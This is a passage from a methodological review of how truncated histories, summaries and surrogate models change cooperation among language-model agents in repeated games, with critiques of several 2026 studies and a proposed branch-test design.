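All seven models were openly available, and the windows were 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds long. In each run, two or three copies of one model played together, and every combination of model, game and window was run three times. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two less familiar ones, the Traveler's Dilemma and a version of the Trust Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each of two players claims between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains 2 extra points and the higher claimant loses 2, so a player benefits from slightly undercutting the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In this version of the Trust Game, two players choose at the same time. They earn 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but a player who defects alone can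 earn 20.

The prompt asked agents to reason briefly before each move. It also told them how many past rounds they could see and that another round would follow with 99 per cent probability. According to the paper's main text, games actually continued with that probability, up to a maximum of 500 rounds. Such games would last about 100 rounds on average, and fewer than one in a hundred would reach round 500. But the appendix describes runs of 500 rounds and quotes an agent's reasoning from round 500. The paper's total of 378,000 pieces of reasoning also equals 7 models × 4 games × 9 windows × 3 runs × 500 rounds. So it seems that every game lasted 500 rounds and that the 99 per cent probability was stated in the prompt but not applied. Going by the prompt, an agent in round 490 could still expect about 100 more rounds, so the approaching end gave it no reason to defect.

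Cooperation fell as agents saw more past rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51.2 per cent with two rounds visible to 9.5 per cent with 80, and its earnings dropped from 8.59 to 5.19 points a round. Liu and colleagues report at least 95 per cent cooperation at every history length for the other ten combinations, but that excludes games with no visible history, in which most models mostly defected because they had nothing to reciprocate. The ten also include lower rates: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 90.2 per cent of the time in the Trust Game with ten rounds visible, and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 0.4 per cent of the time in the Traveler's Dilemma with one round visible. Llama-4-Scout-17B earned 4 points a round in those games, so both agents were evidently claiming 4 repeatedly, which is nearly as profitable as claiming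 5 but does not count as cooperation.

The effect of a shorter history depends on the game as well as the model. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with any window of one round or more, but its cooperation rate in the Trust Game fell from 92.7 per cent with two rounds visible to 7.3 per cent with 80. The window length at which cooperation falls also varies. GPT-OSS-20B's rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 84.9 per cent with three rounds visible, 36.2 per cent with five and 16.7 per cent with 20. Llama-3.3-70B's rate in the Trust Game was 45.7 per cent with 20 rounds visible and 8.3 per cent with 40. A 20-round window would be a fair substitute for an 80-round one for GPT-OSS-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it would overstate Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the Trust Game by 39 percentage points.

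### How often a shorter window would pass

Suppose that the 80-round window stood in for the full history, and that a researcher accepted any shorter window whose average came within 10 points of it. The published averages give the following counts for the 28 combinations:

| Rounds visible | Within 10 points | Over 10 points higher | Over 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
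| 5 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| 20 | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 40 | 25 | 3 | 0 |

When agents can see two or more past rounds, every large error from shortening the window overstates cooperation. Only a one-round window ever lowered cooperation by more than 10 points. Overstating cooperation is the worse error for someone who wants to know whether a group of AI agents will keep cooperating.

The table also shows that a check on one game is a poor guide to another. All seven models pass with a 20-round window in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Traveler's Dilemma the same window overstates cooperation by 54 points for both GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Checking one model in all four games would be no safer, because models differ too. With 20 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B pass in every game, while Gemma-3-12B fails in three of the four, though only narrowly in two of them.

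These counts are generous, because three runs are far too few for an equivalence test. In the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, Llama-4-Scout-17B's three runs had a standard deviation of 24 points. In the Traveler's Dilemma with 40 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B's runs averaged 34.2 per cent cooperation with a standard deviation of 46.6 points, which is consistent with one run of almost constant cooperation and two with hardly any.

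Three runs may agree closely by chance. In the main results, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 5.2 per cent of the time in the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A later table in the same paper, for what appears to be the same setting, reports 21.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22.3. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the second figure comes from a new batch of runs, the first batch made the result look much more stable than it was.

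### Is the 80-round window a full history?

An 80-round history limit doesn't preserve the full history over 500 rounds, but it removes nothing during the first 80, so those rounds allow a real comparison between truncated and complete histories. Liu and colleagues don't report cooperation separately for those rounds, but their payoff figures show roughly what happened.

The average payoffs come in two forms. One counts all rounds equally, and the other counts each round 1 per cent less than the one before, so the first 80 rounds carry about 56 per cent of the total weight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 200 points and mutual defection pays 100, and the average payoff lies between the two. When GPT-OSS-20B agents could see two past rounds, their weighted average was 192.9. They must therefore have averaged at least 187 over the first 80 rounds, even if they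 earned the maximum of 200 in every later round. When they could see 80 past rounds, their weighted average was 134.5, so they can't have averaged more than 162 over the first 80 rounds, even if they earned only 100 in every later round.

Truncating history to two rounds therefore raised cooperation even when the other agents had their complete history. This result comes from only three runs per window, and the payoffs with 80 rounds visible had a standard deviation of 28 points.

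The effect of making 200 or 400 rounds visible is unknown. Many of the cooperation rates are already so low with 80 rounds visible that a longer history could hardly lower them further. Others were still falling between 40 and 80 rounds, such as Llama-4-Scout-17B's in the public goods game, which fell from 57.1 to 45.8 per cent. The ten stable combinations might also change with longer histories, since Llama-3.3-70B's rate in the Trust Game held fairly steady with up to 20 rounds visible and then collapsed when more were shown.

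### Why longer histories reduce cooperation

Liu and colleagues tested whether long histories reduce cooperation simply because models sometimes handle long prompts badly. They kept the Trust Game history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the most recent rounds with invented ones of mutual cooperation. With only two real rounds left, cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, from 9.5 to 84.0 for Gemma-3-12B and from 3.4 to 36.3 for GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 34.8 to 45.4 for Mistral-7B. When half the rounds were real, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation was back down to 10.6 per cent. Since the length stayed the same throughout, the content of the history must have reduced cooperation.

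The likely explanation is that one defection provokes another, and a long window lets the agents see both for dozens of rounds. With a short window, the agents soon stop seeing them and can start afresh. The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. As the window grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B used words such as "trust" and "mutual" less than half as often, although it didn't use more words about risk and betrayal.

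The invented friendly records increased cooperation beyond the effect of hiding old defections. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B each cooperated only about 51 per cent of the time when they saw just two real rounds, and far more often when a friendly past preceded those rounds. A summary that plays down old defections might therefore produce more cooperation than either the complete log or a short window.

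A variant in the Traveler's Dilemma comes closer to the way a summary simplifies. The invented rounds followed the mix of claims that agents really made, but pushed every claim to an extreme, so that 2 and 3 became 2, and 4 and 5 became 5. With two real rounds left in the history, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1 per cent of the time, about the same as with the true record, while Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rose from 35.3 per cent with the true record to 94.5 per cent.

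Liu and colleagues also paired agents with unequal memories. In the Trust Game, a Llama-4-Scout-17B agent that saw two rounds of history cooperated 32.3 per cent of the time with a partner that saw 80, and the partner cooperated 4.2 per cent of the time. Two short-memory agents paired together had cooperated 45.2 per cent of the time. An agent's behaviour thus depends on its partner's memory length as well as its own.

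A researcher might keep the full history for a few agents and truncate it for the rest, but the results need not fall between those of the two uniform groups. In the three-player public goods game, Llama-4-Scout-17B groups cooperated 82.6 per cent of the time when all three agents saw two rounds and 45.8 per cent when all three saw 80. The two mixed groups cooperated 88.7 and 90.1 per cent of the time, more than either uniform group. GPT-OSS-20B was closer to the expected pattern, at least at first. Replacing one short-memory agent with a long-memory agent lowered cooperation from 47.4 to 28.2 per cent, and replacing a second lowered it to 15.9 per cent.

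In another experiment, agents gave only their move, without written reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the Trust Game from 6.9 to 100 per cent, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's in the Traveler's Dilemma from 8.0 to 85.2 per cent. Reasoning can make the effect of a long history much worse, but some models cooperate less with a long history even without reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma without reasoning fell from 96.8 per cent with two rounds visible to 25.3 per cent with 80.

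The results for agents that answered without reasoning look suspicious when the window was three rounds long. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate in the public goods game was 79.2 per cent with three rounds visible and zero at every other window length. Several other models' rates also jump at three rounds to roughly what they are with reasoning, then jump back at five. A mix-up between the runs with and without reasoning seems more likely than a real effect. The results at the other lengths are good reason not to test a window on agents that answer directly and then use it with agents that reason.

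A model update could also make an earlier check invalid. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 pieces of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. Before the training, its cooperation in that game fell from 74.9 per cent with two rounds visible to 50.3 per cent with 80. Afterwards it was 99.9 per cent at both lengths. They take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation, but 98 per cent of the reasoning in that style led to a cooperative move, so the model may just have learned to cooperate. Either way, a fairly small amount of training removed the effect of history length in this game.

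### Memory in other settings

Longer memory also reduced cooperation in a very different simulation. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents, running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a two-dimensional plane for 500 steps. At each step, an agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone nearby, so it could stay near cooperators and avoid defectors. Its prompt listed either no past encounters or up to the last one, two or three with each neighbour, depending on the condition. Cooperation averaged 89.9 per cent over ten runs with no encounters listed, 26.0 per cent with up to one, 13.9 per cent with up to two and 7.8 per cent with up to three.

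This doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues, whose agents usually cooperated much more with one round visible than with none. The agents on the plane could always see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so with no memory they knew about as much as Liu and colleagues' agents did with a one-round window. Window lengths from different simulations can't be compared without knowing what else the prompt contains.

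Each agent on the plane also had random scores for five personality traits. When Hishiki and colleagues left these out, in three runs per condition, cooperation was 96.2 per cent with no past encounters in memory and 50.9 per cent with three. Cutting the memory from three encounters to none raised cooperation by 45 points among these agents, compared with 82 points among agents with personalities. A researcher who tests a shortcut on identical agents may underestimate its effect on a varied population, where a few distrustful agents can set off a wider collapse in cooperation.

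With one encounter listed, clusters of cooperators formed, broke up and formed again throughout the run, whereas with none they merged into one large, stable cluster. A shortcut might reproduce the average of 26 per cent but not this cycle. The results cover only one model. The paper's first version also included Gemma 3 4B, but the revised version omits those results "pending further validation".

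Agents with less history sometimes cooperate less, though. In the cooperative version of Hansen and colleagues' survival game, agents try to maximise the group's energy and can donate their own to revive members who have run out. Without memory of past rounds, the agent running on Gemma4-E4B donated in 16 per cent of its actions, compared with 29 per cent with memory, and the one running on Qwen3-8B in 1 per cent, compared with 13. The agents also chose hard jobs 58 per cent of the time without memory, up from 36, apparently because they couldn't see how often they had failed at them. It's difficult to say how much of the change in giving was a direct effect of memory, because there were five runs per condition and the need for donations depends on who runs out of energy.

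*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) compares complete history with none in CooperBench, a set of tasks in which agents can do each other favours. With 20 runs per condition, complete history raised the rate of favours from 71 to 87.5 per cent for Gemini, lowered it slightly for GPT and barely changed it for DeepSeek. Agents have little reason to exploit each other in these tasks or in the survival game, where they share a goal. The history in both may therefore serve mainly as information about the work, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma it also records past defections.

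### Cutting the history in the middle of a game

Researchers may prefer to start with complete histories and truncate them only once the prompts become expensive. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of cut after 14 rounds of a 20-round game, using two OpenAI models and two Gemini models. Some agents then saw only the last three or seven rounds, others lost the records of their opponent's defections, and a control group kept everything. Average cooperation was lower after the cut in every group, by 4.4 points with three rounds visible, 7.0 with seven and 5.1 with the defections erased. The paper concludes that hostile behaviour had become entrenched by round 14 and persisted after the evidence for it was gone.

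The experiment doesn't show that giving agents less history reduces cooperation, because cooperation also fell by 5.4 points in the control group. In half the runs, agents had no history at any stage, so there was nothing to cut. Among agents that had a history, cooperation fell most in the control group, by 10.0 points, compared with 4.2 to 9.2 points in the other groups.

Even this decline is mostly due to how the paper calculates it. Agents with a history cooperated in the opening round and almost stopped after the first defection, so little cooperation remained by the time of the cut. But the average before the cut includes the opening round. Without that round, it falls from 16.8 to about 10.4 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent after the cut.

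The opponent was a script that defected in every round, so it would have been surprising for cooperation to recover. An agent that sees only the last three rounds still sees three defections, and defecting is the sensible reply. The result therefore doesn't conflict with that of Liu and colleagues, whose agents and their partners could forgive each other's defections.

The round at which truncation begins may still matter, but neither experiment tests this. With a two-round window from the start, a single early defection can drop out of the agents' view before it leads to repeated retaliation. If the same window were introduced after 50 rounds of mutual defection, agents would see only defection and have no reason to try anything else. Two simulations with identical windows in their later rounds could therefore end up with one pair cooperating and the other defecting. Testing this would require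 pairs of language-model agents, windows that begin at several different rounds, and a control group with full history.

In half of Monoli and colleagues' runs, the agents wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in the prompt after the game log was truncated. An agent could therefore lose the record of its opponent's defections but keep its own note that the opponent couldn't be trusted. Truncating only the log is a different shortcut from truncating both the log and the notes, so testing one doesn't show whether the other is accurate.

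### Summaries and retrieved memories

Many long simulations use summaries or retrieved memories instead of truncating the history, but cooperation experiments that compare either with the complete log are hard to find. The nearest is probably *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which varied the form of the history in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents read the past rounds either as a table or as sentences, and in half the conditions they also read summary statistics, such as each player's cooperation rate and how often both had defected. Each condition had 30 runs.

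The largest difference in cooperation between any two of the four versions was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Only the GPT-5.2 difference was statistically significant. Gemini's results evidently varied so much that 30 runs were too few to distinguish 13.8 points from chance. The complete log stayed in the prompt in every version, so the experiment shows what can happen when a researcher rewords the log or adds a summary to it, but not what can happen when a summary replaces it.

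Ye and colleagues also changed the length of the memory window in a social-media simulation, where 100 agents chose whose posts to share or answer. This affected how much agents running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek kept to others who shared their opinions. It had no significant effect on agents running on GPT-5.2, the only model that responded clearly to the form of its history in the first experiment.

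They also gave agents the same description of a strategic player either as a short paragraph or as a bulleted list. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the list lowered cooperation by 75 points, from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent. Against four scripted opponents, the same rewording changed cooperation by only 27 points on average. The effect was also larger against another agent than against scripted opponents for Claude (by 46 points) and Gemini (by 29 points), but it was 9 points smaller for DeepSeek. If changes to the history behave the same way, a test against scripted opponents could make a summary look much safer than it is.

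The missing experiment need not take much compute. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's payoffs with a two-round history already differ from those with the complete history within 80 rounds. A game of that length would be enough to test whether agents given a summary and the last few rounds behave like agents with the complete history, like agents with the two-round history, or like neither.

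## What changes at the moment a summary replaces the record?

When a summary replaces the record, an agent may choose a different next move even though nothing in the game has changed. A branch test measures this directly. The experimenter runs the simulation with the full history up to the round where the summary would replace it, then saves the state: the round number, the balances or the stock of fish, and everything each agent has read and written. Some continuations from that state keep the full history, and others get the summary. Both groups share the same past, so any consistent difference between them must come from the summary.

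### Why split a run instead of comparing whole runs

When whole runs are compared, ordinary variation between games can hide the effect of any single replacement. A long run also contains many summaries, and its final result doesn't show which of them mattered. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a run can succeed despite a poor summary, because the agent finds the missing information again or never needs it. A run can also fail despite a good summary.

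The full-history branch needs several continuations too. If an agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time at the saved point, two continuations with the same full history will start with different moves 32 per cent of the time. Comparing one continuation with the summary to one without it therefore gives almost no evidence about the summary's effect.

In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) ran a branch test with this control on a coding agent. The agent had worked out how to change a terminal program's copy function, but its history filled up before it had written any code. It then carried out its plan in all 15 continuations with the full history and in 13 of 35 with the default summary. Without the 15 controls, indecision alone might have explained the second result. The controls needed a larger context window, and so a slightly different model configuration, but a check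 on another shortcut suggested that this made little difference. Woolford and Suzuki chose this moment because the agent had lost its plan there in the original session, so the result doesn't show how often summaries have this effect.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lacks such a control in its main comparison. It took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three full runs and, for each task, restarted one of those runs partway through with a summary about a tenth as long as the history. The agent solved 56.7 per cent of the tasks on average across summaries by twelve models. Some of the drop from 100 per cent may not be due to the summaries. A task that the agent solves 80 per cent of the time has a 51 per cent chance of passing the three-run filter, and new full-history runs would still fail at it one time in five. Each continuation was also limited to the number of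 actions that the successful run had used from that point, and a continuation with the full history might also need more.

Chen and colleagues did include a different control, in which the agent continued some coding tasks with neither the history nor a summary. When they split the run a quarter of the way through, the agent succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time with neither and 64.0 per cent with a summary. The files it had already changed were apparently enough to work from. Running a branch with neither shows how much a summary could have contributed.

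### Sampling the next action

Min and colleagues studied single agents on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks that an agent completes by writing code to operate simulated apps, such as music and payment apps. The tasks don't involve cooperation, but the method would suit a game. The language model MiniMax-M3 was the agent and also wrote the summaries, updating the previous one whenever the history exceeded its limit.

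In the first design, the team looked at the agent's decisions between one summary and the next. For each decision, they prepared four versions of what the agent read. One contained the full history. The other three began with the previous summary, but the events between that summary and the update appeared word for word in one, were merged into an updated summary in another and were missing from the third. Events after the update were the same in all four. The team sampled 24 next actions from each version, without carrying any out, and compared the mix with that under the full history.

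The measure was total-variation divergence, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each action's probability given the full history and its probability given the summary. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.8 given the full history and 0.6 given the summary. The difference is 0.2 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting, so the divergence is 0.2. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when no action is possible under both versions. Opposite changes don't cancel out, because the divergence is calculated for each decision before averaging. If a summary raises cooperation by 20 percentage points at one decision and lowers it by 20 at another, average cooperation stays the same but the average divergence is 0.2.

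Samples also differ by chance. Two batches of 24 moves from an agent that cooperates 80 per cent of the time will show a divergence of about 0.09 on average, even if the agent read exactly the same text both times. Noise correction is meant to remove this part. Min and colleagues don't give their formula, and the choice matters. Simply subtracting the chance level would remove too much: if the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the measured divergence averages about 0.21, so subtracting 0.09 would leave 0.12 instead of 0.20. The order of their results is therefore easier to interpret than the exact values:

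| Events since the previous summary | Divergence from full history |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word | 0.149 |
| Summarised | 0.233 |
| Omitted | 0.289 |

Compared with keeping the recent events word for word, summarising them added 0.084 to the divergence and omitting them added 0.140. By this rough measure, summarised events kept about two-fifths of their influence on the next action. The experiment doesn't show whether the summaries left things out, misstated the agent's progress or contained the right information in a form the agent failed to use.

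A similar test covered the last decision of each run, when the task was done and the agent only had to finish. Under the tightest limit in this test, about 2,000 tokens, the agent finished in 44.6 per cent of samples with a summary, 66.6 per cent with the full history and 77.2 per cent with truncation. Truncation was best for a user who wants the task finished, but neither shortcut reproduced the full-history rate. Truncation was about 11 points above it and the summary was 22 points below.

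### Letting the continuations run

The second design used closed-loop continuations, in which the agent read the result of each action before choosing the next. Min and colleagues restarted the agent from 590 points where a summary had replaced recent events, and ran 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each. At the first action, the agents with the new summary made an average of 0.108 more blocked actions per continuation, meaning actions for which AppWorld returned an error. The excess varied from step to step but stayed above zero. The agents also repeated earlier calls more often, by 0.031 at the first action and by more at the second, as if they first ran into errors and then went back for information they had lost.

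The comparison branch held the recent events word for word plus the previous summary, if there was one, so it did not always contain the full history. The team ran five continuations per branch for a run's first summary and three for later ones, so the totals imply 275 first summaries and 315 later ones. In more than half the cases, the experiment therefore measured only what the latest summary added to the damage from earlier ones. Measuring the whole effect of summarisation would require keeping the original record and using it in every comparison branch.

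The 590 points are also not independent, since a run's later summaries come from the same task as its first. The team's error bars for this experiment treat each point as a separate observation, so they are probably too narrow. For the sampled actions, the team averaged within tasks first, which avoids the problem.

### Summaries, truncation and reliability

Min and colleagues also compared whole runs on 147 AppWorld tasks. Summaries did no better than simple truncation when the limit was 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. They helped only under the tightest limit, where 72.8 per cent of runs succeeded, compared with 42.2 per cent for truncation. On a separate set of 168 tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens, however, MiniMax-M3 succeeded more often with summaries (71.4 per cent) than with truncation (63.7 per cent). Kimi-K2.7-Code did better with truncation on the same tasks, at 58.3 per cent compared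 with 46.1 per cent for summaries. Both models did much better with the full history, at 85.7 per cent for MiniMax-M3 and 82.7 per cent for Kimi.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) also found large differences between models. Discarding more than usual, for example by having a smaller model write the summaries, lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points on one benchmark and did not affect others. A branch test on one model is therefore weak evidence of how the same summariser will affect another.

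Truncation may do well on AppWorld because the agent can look most things up again, whereas a player can't look up an old promise once it has left the record. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. As they split the run later, from a quarter to three-quarters of the way through, success fell from 52.9 to 34.6 per cent on search tasks, where the evidence exists only in the history, but rose from 64.0 to 86.1 per cent on coding tasks, where much of the progress is in the files. A fishing game has both kinds of information. Summarising the record doesn't change the stock of fish, but it loses a grudge or an apology unless the summary includes it.

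Reliability fell as well. With the full history, MiniMax-M3 solved 77.4 per cent of the 168 tasks in both runs and 94.0 per cent in at least one, so it solved about 17 per cent in only one run. This share rose to 24 per cent with summaries and to 32 per cent with a different summary prompt. Part of the rise follows from the lower success rate, because results can't vary on a task that the agent always solves, but the added variation between runs is still a change to the simulation.

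### Matching actions and retaining facts

A summary can keep all the important facts and still change what the agent does. "B defected in round 12 but has apologised" and "B has apologised but defected in round 12" contain the same facts, yet an agent might forgive B after reading the first and retaliate after reading the second. For this reason, *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks summaries against what the agent does next, tests the facts and the plan separately. In one of its examples, a coding agent had removed a function from one file and was supposed to leave another file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program.

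An agent can also follow a decision after its statement of that decision is gone. None of the three methods that Woolford and Suzuki compared kept the statement, but one kept all the agent's visible messages word for word. With that method, the agent followed its plan in 24 of 35 continuations, compared with 13 under the default summary. In a few of the 24, it recovered the decision with a search tool. But when Woolford and Suzuki stopped the tool from returning the agent's earlier reasoning, the agent still followed the plan in 40 of 70 continuations. The messages after the decision were often enough for the agent to work out what it had intended.

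Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *COMEM*, instead trained a summariser to preserve the actions an agent would take with its full history. They first ran a coding agent with its full history and recorded its action at each step. The summariser, a much smaller model, then wrote several candidate summaries of the history before each step. The agent, which stayed unchanged, read each candidate together with the last few steps and chose an action. The closer this action was to the recorded one, the higher the candidate scored, and training made high-scoring summaries more likely.

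For the decision under test, matching actions is a stricter target than listing all the facts, because the summary must contain what the agent needs at that point in a form that leads it to act as it would have with the full history. The agent DeepSWE solved 41.0 per cent of a set of software problems with the trained summariser, compared with 29.9 per cent with the untrained one and 40.4 per cent with its full history. Two larger agents still scored about 6 points below their full-history results, and both did slightly worse with untrained summaries than with no summary.

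Even DeepSWE, whose success rate barely changed, behaved differently with the trained summaries. It made 40.7 tool calls per problem, compared with 34.4 with the full history. Similarly, two groups in a cooperation study could reach the same average contribution in different ways.

CoMem's reward would need changing before anyone used it for a game, because it compares each choice with a single recorded action. Suppose an agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time at a given point. A perfect summary would preserve that rate, and the agent's move would match the recorded one 68 per cent of the time. A summary that made the agent always cooperate would match 80 per cent of the time, so training would favour that summary and remove the occasional defections that can start a collapse. Comparing move probabilities, as Min and colleagues do, avoids this. The reward also measures how similar two actions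 are as text, so two messages that differ only in "cooperate" and "defect" might count as nearly the same.

A summary can lose a fact that matters later and still lead the agent to the same next action. For example, a promise that takes effect in round 80 may not affect the move in round 31. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a summariser to retain information in general by rewarding summaries from which another model could reconstruct deleted parts of the history. In the paper's tests, it solved 59 per cent of coding problems, compared with 57 per cent for CoMem, and scored 0.48 on search questions, compared with CoMem's 0.32. The gap on search may be partly due to training data, since CoMem's main version was trained only on coding tasks. Both results measure task success, so they do not show which summariser keeps an agent closer to its full-history behaviour.

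### A branch test for a group

A researcher could extend the branch test to cooperation as follows. This is a proposal, not a description of an existing study. Take the five-agent game from the cost example, played as a public goods game with public messages. Everyone contributes generously for 28 rounds, then agent C gives nothing in round 29 and apologises in round 30. The researcher saves the state and continues from it in five ways:

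| Branch | What the agents read |
|---|---|
| Full history | All five read rounds 1 to 30 word for word |
| Event verbatim | All five read a summary of rounds 1 to 28, then rounds 29 and 30 word for word |
| Event summarised | All five read a summary of rounds 1 to 30 |
| Event omitted | All five read a summary of rounds 1 to 28 only |
| One agent summarised | One of C's partners reads a summary of rounds 1 to 30, and the others read everything |

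The third branch applies the shortcut as a long simulation would. The second and fourth show whether the shortcut's effect comes from how it treats the defection and apology or from the loss of older rounds. In the last branch, any change in the first move comes directly from one agent's summary, and later rounds show how the others react. The researcher needs branches with uniform memories and with mixed ones, because mixed groups don't always behave like something between the two uniform groups.

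In the third branch, each agent should get its own summary if that is how the long simulation will work. One agent's summary may include the apology while another's leaves it out, and the two agents may then disagree about whether to forgive C. A single shared summary would hide this. Summaries also vary from one attempt to the next, so writing a new set for each of the 30 continuations is better than reusing one set, which might show only whether that set was good or bad.

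Two outcomes are useful to measure. The first is each agent's next contribution, sampled many times without playing the round. Total-variation divergence is a poor measure here because it treats a change from 20 points to 19 the same as a change from 20 to 0, whereas the Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of the change. The second is the group's average contribution over the next ten rounds, with the agents reacting to one another.

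Each saved state should come from a separate game and count as one observation. Suppose each branch has five continuations per state, and the cooperation rate varies across them with a standard deviation of 0.20. The difference between two branches would then have a standard deviation of about 0.13 from chance alone. If the summary's real effect also varies between states, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the total standard deviation is 0.15. With an equivalence margin of 0.10, about 20 states would give an 80 per cent chance of passing the equivalence test if the average effect is zero. At 100 tokens per agent per round, playing the 20 games to round 30 and running the full-history continuations would take about 110 million tokens, as many as 35 full games of 50 rounds.

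The researcher should decide in advance how to choose the states. In a group that has always cooperated, almost any summary will lead to continued cooperation, so random states from such games would make a poor summariser look safe. Using only states that follow a defection would exaggerate the summariser's average effect. It would be best to include both kinds and report them separately. Forcing C to defect would produce more states that follow a defection, but C's history would then contain a move it didn't choose, which might make its later behaviour unusual.

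### What a short branch misses

A few steps are often enough to catch an immediate error. In *Slipstream*, Chen and colleagues measured how soon a faulty summary first visibly changed what the agent did. On web searches, 97 per cent of these changes appeared at the first step and all of them by the second. On coding tasks, 60 per cent appeared at the first step and 88 per cent by the third. But these figures leave out errors that stayed hidden, and they don't show how much harm an error did later.

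Small losses can also add up, because each summary builds on the last. A single summary is therefore the most favourable case, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. If each rewrite has a 95 per cent chance of keeping C's apology, a test of one rewrite will usually find nothing wrong, but the apology has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 rewrites. Consistent with this, Min and colleagues found in their whole runs that summaries did more damage on tasks that took more steps.

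A summary's effect can also be delayed by how the group behaves. A summary that makes agents slightly less forgiving may have no effect for ten rounds if nobody defects, then cause cooperation to collapse after a single defection in round 60. To catch these delayed effects, the researcher can make the branches longer and include several summaries in a row. But once agents in the two branches make different moves, they are responding to different events as well as reading different records, and the test becomes increasingly like a comparison of whole runs.

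## Do cheap models that replace the agents reproduce what the group does?

A surrogate is a model that is fitted to a language model's decisions and takes less computing to run. In published tests, some surrogates reproduced the mix of group outcomes to within a few percentage points, while others missed a group's average opinion by about 25 percentage points. Nearly all these tests used agents that exchange opinions. No published study seems to have compared a surrogate with full runs of a repeated cooperation game.

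### Predicting one decision and running a whole game

Experimenters usually test a surrogate on recorded runs by giving it the true history up to a certain round and comparing its prediction with the language model's actual decision. This measures one-step accuracy. In a closed-loop run, the surrogate gets only the starting state, and its own decisions become the history from then on. It therefore has to respond to situations that its own errors created, and such situations may be rare in the recorded runs.

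Suppose groups of five agents play a 50-round public goods game and cooperate in 98 per cent of their decisions. A surrogate that always cooperates is right 98 per cent of the time, but cooperation in its groups never collapses. Another surrogate that defects by mistake once in every hundred decisions may look just as accurate, but it will make two or three mistakes in each game of 250 decisions, and any of them could start a cycle of retaliation that the language model would have avoided.

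El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, measured both kinds of accuracy. In most of their runs, 32 agents answered a maths problem or took a side on a political statement, then exchanged short messages and reconsidered over eight rounds. Some connections between agents were friendly and others unfriendly. The surrogate gives the probability that agent *i* takes the side labelled +1 in the next round:

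P(*s*ᵢ = +1) = σ(*aF*ᵢ + *bU*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)

Here *F*ᵢ is the sum of the friendly neighbours' current opinions, each +1 or −1, and *U*ᵢ is the same sum for the unfriendly neighbours. *g*ᵢ is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. The weights *a* and *b* come from the recorded runs, and σ turns the total into a probability.

Opinions rarely changed from one round to the next, so a rule that predicts no change would usually be right. El and colleagues therefore gave equal weight to four cases, which were switching to or staying on each of the two sides. The no-change rule scores 50 per cent for single steps on this measure. The surrogate scored 75 to 86 per cent, depending on the language model and question type, and 61 to 77 per cent in closed-loop runs.

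Part of that drop would occur even with a perfect surrogate, because full runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently. Comparing the surrogate with a simpler rule allows for this, since the randomness affects both. One such rule ignores the network and uses the group's average opinion. Compared with that rule, using the network raised one-step accuracy by 27 points and closed-loop accuracy by 20 for GPT-4o-mini on political statements. For Gemma-3n-E4B on maths problems, it raised one-step accuracy by 8 points and closed-loop accuracy by only 0.1.

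The surrogate was better at reproducing the overall mix of outcomes. El and colleagues sorted the groups into five types, such as those that kept their first majority and those that reversed it. The surrogate's share of each type was off by about 3 percentage points on average for maths problems and 5 for political statements, and by about 10 at worst. The mix was this close even though too many of the surrogate's agents kept switching sides.

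For this comparison, El and colleagues sampled each opinion from the predicted probabilities instead of always choosing the more likely one. A cooperation study would need to do the same, because if an agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time, a surrogate that always makes the more likely move will never defect.

### Replacing a share of the decisions

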